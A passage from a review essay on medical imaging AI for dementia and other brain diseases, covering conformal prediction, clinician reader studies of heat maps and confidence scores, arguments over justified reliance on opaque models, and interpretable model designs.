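Groups defined by patient characteristics come closer to what the neurologist wants, but each group needs enough calibration patients. The minimum is nine at a tolerated error of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. With fewer, the position in step 3 is higher than the number of patients, and the strict rule is to list every diagnosis. Even the minimum can be unreliable, because a threshold from nine patients would cover less than 80% of the group about one time in seven.

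Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, used measurements from a single visit to forecast amyloid, tau (another protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease), brain damage and cognition up to four years ahead. They predicted a range for each measurement and counted a forecast as right only if every measurement at a later visit fell within its range. They used data from 400 people in ADNI and 658 in OASIS-3.

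The table gives the coverage of one of two forecasting models for four high-risk groups in ADNI, with a target of 95%. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

| Group | Visits tested | One threshold for everyone | Separate threshold | Zhong and colleagues' combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| Diagnosed Alzheimer's disease | 55 | 95% | 76% | 95% |
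| More severe dementia | 40 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 97% | 92% | 96% |

Separate thresholds made coverage worse in all four groups, because each round of testing had only about 73 calibration patients to divide among them. When a group was too small, Zhong and colleagues used its largest error as the threshold instead of giving an infinitely wide range. With *n* patients in the group, this method gives an average coverage of n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one patient and 67% for two. In the earlier example, only four of 1,000 patients with Alzheimer's disease shared the invented patient's sex, age band, infarct and type of scanner. Using the largest error among those four as the threshold would give 80% coverage on average.

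Forecasts for patients with more severe dementia are badly wrong more often, so a threshold suited to the whole population is too narrow for them. Adding more patients of every kind would not help, because the shared threshold would still reflect the majority, whose outcomes are easier to forecast.

Zhong and colleagues report that high-risk groups fell short of the target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 shortfalls to the shared threshold. But in their detailed results, the shared threshold exceeded the target or came within one point of it in at least 17 of the 68 combinations. That leaves at most 51 larger shortfalls, so the 57 probably include failures of separate thresholds.

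The combined method reuses patients from several rounds to enlarge each group, then gives each group a separate threshold that can't produce narrower ranges than the shared one. It restored coverage for nearly every group but widened the ranges. For severe dementia, they were about 1.6 times as wide as with a shared threshold calculated from the same enlarged data. With 40 visits, though, 95% coverage means 38 correct forecasts, so the restored figures are imprecise.

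Weighting the calibration patients corrects for a known difference between hospitals. Suppose 10% of calibration patients have an old infarct, but 30% of patients at the community hospital do. Each calibration patient with an infarct counts three times, and each of the others counts 0.78 times (70% divided by 90%). The threshold becomes the misfit below which 90% of the total weight lies, with an allowance for the new patient's own weight. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) cites work by Tibshirani and others on adjusting for patients who are not exchangeable, and warns clinicians that its own guarantee holds only on average.

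Unequal weights make the threshold less precise. By a common rule of thumb, 100 patients weighted this way give about the same precision as 69 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't help if the calibration group contains nobody with an infarct, as in a collection that excluded people with strokes. And although weighting corrects the proportions, the resulting 90% is still an average over the community hospital's patients, so a 90% guarantee for an individual patient is no more attainable than before.

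### Studies of brain disease

Several neurological studies have used conformal prediction, but most of them did not give the model scans. In an early example, summarised by Vazquez and Facelli, Pereira and colleagues predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to dementia, using patients from ADNI and the Cognitive Complaints Cohort. The prediction sets contained the true outcome at the promised rate, but too few of them were specific enough for clinical use. Vazquez and Facelli do not state the model's inputs, but they left most image-analysis papers out of their review, so this is probably not evidence about raw scans.

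In the largest study, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish relapsing multiple sclerosis from the later, progressive form, which doctors typically recognise about three years late. They used records from the Swedish register, such as age, disability ratings, treatments, relapses and counts of lesions seen on MRI. They calibrated the method separately for each form on 720 patients with 5,771 visits, and tested it on 3,595 others with 28,323 visits.

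| Chosen coverage | One diagnosis, correct | One diagnosis, wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 26,100 visits (92%) | 2,073 (7.3%) | 150 (0.5%) |
| 95% | 25,467 (90%) | 1,437 (5.1%) | 1,419 (5.0%) |
| 99% | 22,940 (81%) | 382 (1.3%) | 5,001 (17.7%) |

The error rates were close to the chosen ones, and no set was empty. Raising coverage from 93% to 99% avoids 1,691 errors and adds 4,851 visits for a neurologist to review, or about three reviews for each error avoided. The study concentrates on 93% because that level gave the most correct single diagnoses. But at that level the method added very little to the plain classifier, because it flagged only one visit in 190.

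The results of Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues count against their claim that calibration by class makes the predictions reliable for individuals. At 93%, 158 patients, about 4% of those tested, accounted for more than half of the wrong diagnoses, averaging about seven errors each. For such a patient, the 93% is a poor guide to the next visit. Some of these errors may be early detections. In most of the frequently misclassified patients with a recorded relapsing form, the model identified progressive disease before it was entered in the register, and the entry may have been late. But others had high disability ratings because they had recovered poorly from relapses, and the model repeatedly misclassified this as progression. The study also did not test patients outside Sweden.

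In *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy*, Hofling, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied normal pressure hydrocephalus, a treatable build-up of fluid in the brain that can resemble Alzheimer's disease. Their inputs were age, sex and laboratory measurements of spinal fluid. They had 120 patients with the condition and 152 with other cognitive disorders, too few to set aside a calibration group, so they added each new patient to the data under each possible diagnosis in turn and recalculated the misfits. They report accuracies of 94% for hydrocephalus and 97% for the other disorders. Of the 80 hydrocephalus patients who had a brain biopsy, 58 also had signs of Alzheimer's disease in the tissue. Asking which single label is true may be the wrong question for patients like these, and for the invented patient too if she has both Alzheimer's disease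 and vascular damage.

Two studies did use brain images. Samanta and colleagues used conformal prediction to produce their brain-age ranges, which predict age rather than a disease. Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, applied the method to five types of bleeding on head CT. They calibrated it on 1,546 slices from scans on which three radiologists had agreed. The software flagged a slice as difficult if its prediction set contained two types of bleeding, or both the presence and absence of one type. It flagged 99.7% of 6,856 slices from scans on which the radiologists had disagreed, and none of the test slices from scans on which they had agreed.

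Such a clean separation is surprising, because a scan that divides radiologists can still contain many easy slices. Gamble and colleagues also chose the cut-off by trying many values on the test slices, instead of fixing a tolerated error rate beforehand. So the study suggests that these sets can identify difficult scans, but it doesn't test whether they keep to an error rate set in advance. Slices from one patient also resemble each other, so 1,546 slices carry much less information than 1,546 patients would. To guarantee an error rate per patient, a hospital needs to calibrate on patients, with one misfit for each.

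## Do explanations and uncertainty scores improve clinicians' decisions?

A heat map or a warning helps a patient only if the clinician makes a better decision after seeing it. Researchers usually test this with a reader study. Clinicians judge scans with and without the software's help, and the researchers count how often their answers match the known diagnoses.

### Neurosurgeons grading gliomas

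The evidence closest to the neurologist's situation comes from brain MRI. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training. Each surgeon looked at 25 scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma. They first answered on their own, then could change their answer after seeing the network's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heat map. The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

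The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the network's prediction, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002). With the heat map as well, it was 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant (p = 0.35). A second look at the scan probably doesn't explain the first increase, because the surgeons changed their answers at that stage only when the network disagreed with them. Even with both the prediction and the heat map, they were only about as accurate as the network alone (88.0%).

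The order may have put the heat map at a disadvantage. The surgeons saw it only after answering twice, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons may have been reluctant to change their answers again. A study could test this by showing some surgeons the map before the prediction.

The five surgeons who also gave interviews all found the maps most useful when the network's answer differed from theirs, and several said the maps drew their attention to small second tumours they might have missed. But the surgeons couldn't tell from the maps what the network had detected in a coloured area. One surgeon wondered whether a coloured spot marked dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour. This surgeon said the maps "were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything", except where there were several tumours.

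Another surgeon would not trust a prediction, even a correct one, if the colour lay outside the tumour. That rule works only if sensible-looking maps tend to accompany correct answers. The surgeons rated each map from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their own judgement. In the examples that Jin and colleagues show, the map for one correct prediction averaged 3.1 and the map for one wrong prediction averaged 6.7. (They question the recorded diagnosis for the second scan, so that prediction may have been right after all.)

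### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Average accuracy can hide both, because it can rise even when the model causes clinicians to make new errors. We can separate the surgeons' decisions by whether the network was right, using the counts that Jin and colleagues report.

| | Decisions | Surgeon alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
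|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 670 | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Network wrong | 89 | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| All | 759 | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |

The prediction made surgeons more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the network was usually right. (The gain in the last row is smaller than in the published averages, which give every surgeon equal weight, including six who stopped early.)

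The surgeons under-relied on the network more often than they over-relied on it. They switched to the network's answer in only 36 of the 94 decisions where they were wrong at first and it was right, and in eight of the 50 where they were right at first and it was wrong. If they had accepted every correct prediction and kept their own answer whenever the network was wrong, they would have been right 95% of the time. The heat map brought them little closer to that figure, as it led to only 13 changes, nine of them correct.

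The network's prediction raised surgeons' accuracy by 5.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 9.0 when it was wrong. If surgeons reacted the same way to a network that was right less than about 63% of the time, its predictions would make them less accurate overall. A classifier's accuracy can be that low on scans from one source, as *HybridDualPathNet*'s was on its ADNI slices.

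These figures are rough because the 89 decisions in the second row come from only three scans, including the one with the doubtful diagnosis. Those scans were also hard for the surgeons, who were right only 56% of the time before they saw the prediction. If clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same scans as the network, they will catch fewer of its errors than their overall accuracy suggests.

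### Heat maps and confidence in other kinds of imaging

Two studies outside brain imaging added a confidence figure. In the first, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists judged 200 breast lesions on mammograms. All the lesions were rated BI-RADS 4, meaning suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 99 were malignant. The radiologists were right 75.0% of the time without help, 75.3% with a heat map, and 77.8% with a heat map, a prediction and the network's certainty. When they changed a judgement because of the heat map alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% when they had all three.

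The results for the heat map alone are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether it helped slightly, had no effect or did slight harm. A sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.7% imply an accuracy of about 76.5%, not the reported 75.3%. Accuracy should also have fallen below the original 75.0% if most of the changes were wrong.

The study also can't show whether the certainty figure helped, because the radiologists saw it together with the prediction. All four said the figure affected their trust, and they reported reconsidering their answer when it was 70 to 80% and the heat map looked plausible. But the figure was the network's ordinary score, which may be poorly calibrated, so they could have relied on it too much.

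With the network's help, the radiologists did better than they or the network had done alone, a more encouraging result than in the glioma study. The network's sensitivity and specificity imply that it was right about 73% of the time, slightly less often than the radiologists. A person and a network can do better together when they make different errors. The result needs repeating because the study included only four radiologists, all from one hospital.

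Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a much worse model for detecting abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and on one it missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence in its wrong answer. The participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, were each assigned three examinations. They judged each image first without AI feedback and then with a Grad-CAM heat map. After an examination's last image, they saw the model's overall diagnosis and its confidence.

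| | No AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, model right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

After participants saw the model's diagnosis, their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, especially among students. Across all participants, only the rise was statistically significant. Some of the rise may have come from seeing all the images before giving a final answer. But the extra images should also have helped when the model was wrong, and accuracy fell in those cases, so the model's advice probably had an effect.

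Students said the heat map had changed their minds in 23.5% of their responses, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. They said the model's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7%, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Rainey and colleagues group the error the model made with 99.3% confidence with its other errors, so their results don't show whether high confidence made a wrong answer more persuasive.

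On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Lower trust was reasonable because the model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. But a general loss of trust doesn't help a clinician decide which answers to reject, and Rainey and colleagues don't report trust separately for right and wrong answers.

The conditions were also poor. More than 40% of the participants used a mobile phone, and unaided accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Experienced readers at proper screens might react differently.

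### Explanations of a biased model

Few of the errors in these studies were chosen to test whether an explanation could expose them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used deliberately biased models to test this, though in hospital medicine rather than neuroradiology. They randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without image-based explanations. According to HealthDay (2023), the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely three possible causes were. Two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy.

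An ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models seriously reduced it, and explanations didn't restore it. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why someone can't breathe. The clinicians were shown this and were still misled. A neurologist could similarly see colour over the 72-year-old woman's infarct and still accept the score of 0.87.

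Later work has had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and discussed some related experiments. In one of those experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. An eye-tracking study found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and were harder to understand.

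Explanations that let clinicians compare cases or evidence have done better so far. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the model. These results give some support to the proposal by Baselli and colleagues to show a radiologist the nearest training cases. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparison makes clinicians weigh alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. In a larger experiment with 118 participants, explanations based on examples also did better than heat maps, but the participants were not experts.

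### Withholding doubtful predictions

There is much less evidence on uncertainty. Of the 51 studies in the review, 37 tested attribution methods and only two tested explanations based on uncertainty.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) instead tested withholding a model's predictions when they were likely to do harm, again using written cases of acute respiratory failure. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a computer's advice. Clinicians had to decide which of three possible causes to treat, and a patient could have more than one. In one condition, they saw the model's predictions for all three causes. In another, they were told when a prediction had been withheld and made that decision without it.

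Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. One possible explanation is that they took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. If the hospital's classifier withheld its result for the woman, the neurologist could likewise mistake that for weak evidence that she doesn't have the condition.

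A real system would probably achieve less, because real uncertainty measures miss many errors. The experiment was designed to study the clinicians' response, so it assumed that the software could already identify potentially harmful predictions. However, a hospital can send a scan to a neuroradiologist when the software withholds its prediction, whereas the clinicians in the experiment had to decide by themselves. That might prevent some of the missed treatments, but the experiment didn't test it.

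### Opinions and decisions

Whether explanations appear to work depends strongly on how researchers evaluate them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Researchers usually measure understanding and trust with questionnaires, but they need cases with known answers to measure performance.

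Ud Din and colleagues counted how often studies with a direct measure found a positive effect.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Explanations did best on clinicians' ratings of usefulness and worst on safety. Clinicians' opinions can also be wrong. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. More trust is a benefit only when the predictions are likely to be correct.

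Even the figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count the glioma study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that increase came before the surgeons saw a heat map. To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare the prediction plus explanation with the prediction alone, and report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

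It is difficult to collect enough wrong answers from a good model. The glioma study, for example, had only three misclassified scans. Some researchers therefore simulate the model and choose its errors themselves. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded such studies from their review because real models and explanation methods have limitations that designers must consider. Researchers can also use a real model and select more of the cases it gets wrong. This gives a better estimate of over-reliance, but the study's overall accuracy no longer reflects ordinary use.

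### From reader studies to routine care

Reader studies also leave out much of what happens in a clinic. The neurosurgeons saw only MRI scans, without symptoms or history, so the prediction may have mattered more to them than it would to a neurologist who has also examined the patient. They also had to answer before seeing the prediction. In a hospital, the prediction may already be on the screen when clinicians open the scan, and it could influence what they look for.

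The mix of patients is different too. Eighteen of the 25 gliomas were glioblastomas, and about half of the breast lesions were malignant. Where a disease is rare, clinicians may see so many false alarms that they start to ignore positive results, an effect that a short study with many sick patients can't show.

Tests in working hospitals have had conflicting results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. The two studies involved different specialties and different explanations, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

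None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a model, stopped looking at its explanations, or lost some of their skill. Ud Din and colleagues also found that almost none measured what happened to patients. A more accurate diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease might lead to better treatment, but it might change nothing if the neurologist would have ordered an amyloid test anyway.

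A hospital could collect some of this evidence itself. Neurologists could record their own diagnosis before opening the classifier's result, then record whether they changed it. Once further tests or follow-up had settled the diagnosis, the hospital could count how many changes helped and how many did harm, counting patients with old infarcts separately.

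## Must a clinician understand the model to be justified in relying on it?

In the reader studies, heat maps did little to help clinicians reject wrong predictions. But a neurologist might still need an explanation, because she has to justify her decision to the patient and perhaps later to colleagues. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether she can do that without understanding how the model produced its score.

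### Giving reasons and taking responsibility

In *Your evidence?*, Heinrichs and Eickhoff (2019) treat a diagnosis as a claim that a doctor must be able to give reasons for. They draw on a philosophical account in which understanding means knowing how the things one knows are connected. Suppose a model gives a patient a high risk of Parkinson's disease, but the MRI, laboratory tests and history point the other way. The doctor knows how those findings relate to one another, but she can't tell which evidence to discount because she doesn't know whether the model detected something they don't show or made a mistake.

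They argue that opacity also makes it harder to assign responsibility. After a wrong diagnosis, other doctors can normally review the evidence and judge whether their colleague missed something obvious or made a mistake any expert would have made, but they can't review what happened inside a black box.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff accept that many patients don't want the details. Someone who has a blood test is usually content if the doctor understands it, but would be uneasy to learn that the doctor didn't know why the result mattered.

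They also accept that a good track record justifies some reliance on a model, but they doubt that a record alone lets a doctor weigh the output against conflicting evidence. That doubt goes too far, because a doctor can sometimes do this without any knowledge of the network. The 72-year-old woman's positive result multiplied her odds of Alzheimer's disease by six, which raised the probability from 30% to 72%. Combining results is harder when the evidence overlaps. Suppose a neuroradiologist also reports a small hippocampus, a finding four times as likely in people with the disease. If the two results are independent among people with the disease and among those without it, her odds become 72:7, a probability of 91%. If the classifier responded only to the same shrinkage, the probability may stay near 72%. Knowing what drove the score would help the neurologist choose between these figures,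 but so would a study that recorded both results in the same patients.

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* sets out two conditions that philosophers usually place on responsibility, one about what a person knew or should have known and the other about their power to influence the outcome. The neurologist decides whether to act on the 0.87, and she can ask whether the developer tested the classifier on patients with old infarcts. If she doesn't ask, her colleagues can criticise her for that without seeing inside the network.

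However, a clinician can ask only about problems she has reason to suspect. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an invented case in which a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department mildly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the software relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Doctors who knew this could have foreseen the problem for anyone on beta-blockers, but the vendor would not disclose how the model weighted its inputs. Putting all the blame on the doctors would be unfair. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also considers the institution that chose the software and the scientists who designed it.

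### Reliability without understanding

*Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the philosopher Alex London, who holds that careful testing matters more than explanation because medical knowledge is often fragmentary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials later found that less drastic operations gave similar survival.

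Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position. They apply to medical AI a theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán and another colleague, Formanek, had earlier worked out for computer simulations. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence for that:

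- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and real data.
- Its results don't depend on an arbitrary feature of the model.
- Similar systems have a good record.
- Experts in the field have examined and approved it.

*From understanding to justifying* applies the theory to forensic evidence. It says the theory allows occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

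Durán and Jongsma also object to programs that explain a black box, because if the program that draws a heat map is itself opaque, the user has exchanged one black box for another. This is a fair criticism of an untested map, but researchers can test a mapping method just as they test a classifier. Siegel and colleagues did this with the Biobank scans. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They write in the abstract that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

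A defender of reliability can add that human experts are opaque too, since a radiologist often can't say how she recognised a lesion. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts this but argues that the comparison fails in clinical diagnosis, partly because a colleague can answer questions and be held to account. The neurologist can ask the radiologist about the infarct. The answer may not describe how the radiologist first reached her opinion, but she can look at the scan again with the infarct in mind.

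Even a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Among doctors who all put safety first, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation can be enough to justify relying on AI for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient make together. In an example he takes from other philosophers, software recommends a double mastectomy. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, which she can't learn from the software's good record.

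Holm's argument is convincing for a ranking of treatments, which depends partly on what the patient values, but weaker for a diagnostic score. The 72-year-old will want to know what is wrong with her memory, how sure the neurologist is, and what else it could be. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* argues that doctors should be able to retrace their reasoning, or at least reconstruct it afterwards. If the neurologist orders an amyloid test because of the 0.87 and the result is positive, she can give the patient that result as a reason without explaining the score. If she proposed treatment on the score alone, she would have no such reason to give.

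### Which group does the patient belong to?

Reliability describes how a classifier performs on a group of cases, and every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose the classifier has given positive results to 100 women in their seventies, 85 of them correctly, and to 20 people with old infarcts, ten of them correctly. Four people belong to both groups, and their results could all be right or all be wrong without changing either figure. The neurologist therefore can't tell from these figures whether her patient's positive result has an 85% chance of being correct, a 50% chance, or some other chance. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which John Venn described in 1866.

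This problem is a difficulty for computational reliabilism, because "most of the time" justifies a belief about this woman only if somebody has chosen the right group. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, which advises on cancer treatment, is not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. If reliability can differ between hospitals, it can also differ between patients in the same hospital.

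Every test has this problem, as does every doctor's experience. Doctors usually deal with it by using the narrowest group that still has enough cases. But estimates from small groups are imprecise (ten correct results out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%), and this rule doesn't determine which of two overlapping groups to use.

A hospital with many patients can use follow-up to settle some disagreements between classifiers. Suppose two well-tested classifiers give the same 200 patients with old infarcts average scores of 0.80 and 0.40. If follow-up shows that 84 of them (42%) have the disease, the first classifier is clearly wrong about this group, and its developer can correct it. Repeating this process would remove most disagreements about large groups, but it would not help with a group of four patients.

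The comparison with drugs suggests another reply, which partly concedes the opposing view. Nobody fully knows how lithium steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they are careful with patients whose kidneys are failing, without needing a separate trial for each one. This partial knowledge helps them judge which differences between patients matter. Similarly, a neurologist who knew that a classifier used only the temporal lobes could worry less about an infarct in the cerebellum.

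This suggests that the neurologist needs either to see results from testing the model on patients who share her patient's unusual features, or to understand what the model relies on well enough to judge whether those features matter. She doesn't need to follow the network's calculations. *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises or that clinicians use it well.

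### Explaining the black box or replacing it

Ghassemi and colleagues, whose 2021 article Holm discusses, doubt that heat maps can provide such knowledge. A map doesn't show what the model found in the coloured area, so clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they consider important, and are reassured without being better informed. Ghassemi and colleagues favour rigorous validation in many different populations, including evidence that patients do better.

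*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a system, improve the combined accuracy of clinician and software, and help the clinician justify a decision. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies molecular behaviour but still explains much about real gases. The comparison is fair in principle, but physicists have measured where the gas law holds and where it fails, and few attribution methods have been tested comparably on brain scans. The reader studies also support Ghassemi and colleagues, since the heat map barely changed the neurosurgeons' accuracy. But their remedy doesn't help the neurologist if nobody has validated the classifier on patients like hers.

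The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would exclude black boxes from high-stakes decisions such as those in medicine. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, she argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any black box. Rudin also thinks explanations of a black box must be wrong, because they misrepresent how it reaches its output. For example, if a simple explanation matches a network's output for 90% of patients, a neurologist can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10%.

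London objects that interpretable models often take much longer to train. A hospital will care more about accuracy. Heinrichs and Eickhoff describe a general trade-off in which linear models and small decision trees are the easiest to interpret and neural networks are the most accurate. But they add that this holds only when there is plenty of training data. Neuroimaging often lacks that much data, which they think may be why simple models have done so well there.

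### Regional volumes in a simple model

The decision tree in the Rome study, which used a few regional volumes, is one such model. Heinrichs and Eickhoff also count linear support vector machines among the most interpretable models. In Wen and colleagues' study, a support vector machine did slightly better than the whole-brain neural network on unseen patients in nearly every test, and much better at predicting which Australian patients with mild impairment would get worse.

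The simpler model was therefore no less accurate on these tasks, which supports Rudin. But the networks were early ones, and a sum over many measurements is harder to follow than a short decision tree. A fixed list of volumes could also easily miss bleeding and tumours, which can appear almost anywhere.

A readable model also reduces the reference-class problem. If the woman's infarct lies outside the regions that a tree uses and the software has measured those regions correctly, the infarct can't have changed the tree's answer much. The neurologist can check the measurements by looking at the outlines, but she can't tell from them whether the answer means the same thing in someone who has had a stroke. The Rome study excluded people with such damage, so its cut-offs may not predict what will happen to this patient.

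### Concepts and prototypes

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether an image shows certain features that experts have named, then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Suppose a network estimates "small hippocampus" at 0.9 and "enlarged ventricles" at 0.8 for the woman, and the last step is

raw number = 3 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 2 = 1.9

This gives a score of 0.87. If the neurologist sees that the ventricles have enlarged only beside the infarct, she can set the second concept to 0, which lowers the score to 0.67. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of correction.

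A neural network still estimates the concepts from the image, and its estimates can carry hidden information, a fault called leakage. If blurred scans were more often from patients with dementia, training could raise the hippocampus estimate for blurred scans. An estimate of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7 would raise the score from 0.79 to 0.87, even though blur is not one of the concepts. Restricting each concept to yes or no reduces how much hidden information it can carry.

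Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, work with a related design that goes through concepts one at a time, as questions. At each step it picks the question with the largest value of

I(answer; diagnosis | answers so far)

which measures how much the answer should reduce the remaining doubt about the diagnosis. It stops when it is sure enough, so the explanation is a short list of questions and answers.

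The original version treats every answer about a concept as equally dependable. In an example from Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, a model for bowel cancer checks whether the lymph nodes look abnormal, and the network outputs yes or no even if the image doesn't show them. They tried two remedies. One skips concepts whose predictions are too uncertain, and the other takes each concept's uncertainty into account when choosing which to check next. They used five datasets of skin, X-ray, ultrasound and blood-cell images, but no brain scans. The second remedy was the most accurate of the interpretable models on four of the five. Because that ranking compares only interpretable models, it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose compared with a black box. The loss depends partly on the list of concepts, since the design assumes that the list contains everything relevant to the diagnosis.

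During training, a prototype model learns a set of typical image patches, called prototypes, for each diagnosis, without needing named concepts. It then compares patches of a new scan with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to get a score. The software can show the neurologist the patch from her patient's scan beside the prototype it resembled. These comparisons determine the score, unlike the nearest cases that Baselli and colleagues proposed to display.

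But the network also learns what counts as similar, and it may match two patches of temporal lobe because both are blurred. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues warn that learned parts don't always match features people would recognise, and that prototypes may not suit some medical tasks. Detecting Alzheimer's disease could be one such task, because the disease thins tissue over wide areas and a single patch may not look typical of it.

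### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. Software searches for a new image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

distance(x, x′) + λ × [score(x′) − target score]²

Here x is the patient's scan, and λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original. The method doesn't change the classifier, so accuracy stays the same.

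The search needs a further restriction, because changes too small to see may be enough to alter the classifier's output. Developers therefore often use a second network, trained on real scans, that produces only realistic brain images. That network can introduce changes of its own. If it was trained on sharp scans of healthy people, it might enlarge the woman's hippocampus and remove the blur at the same time. The hospital would then have to undo the changes one by one and rerun the classifier to find out which one mattered. The swap test for the infarct works the same way but involves only one change.

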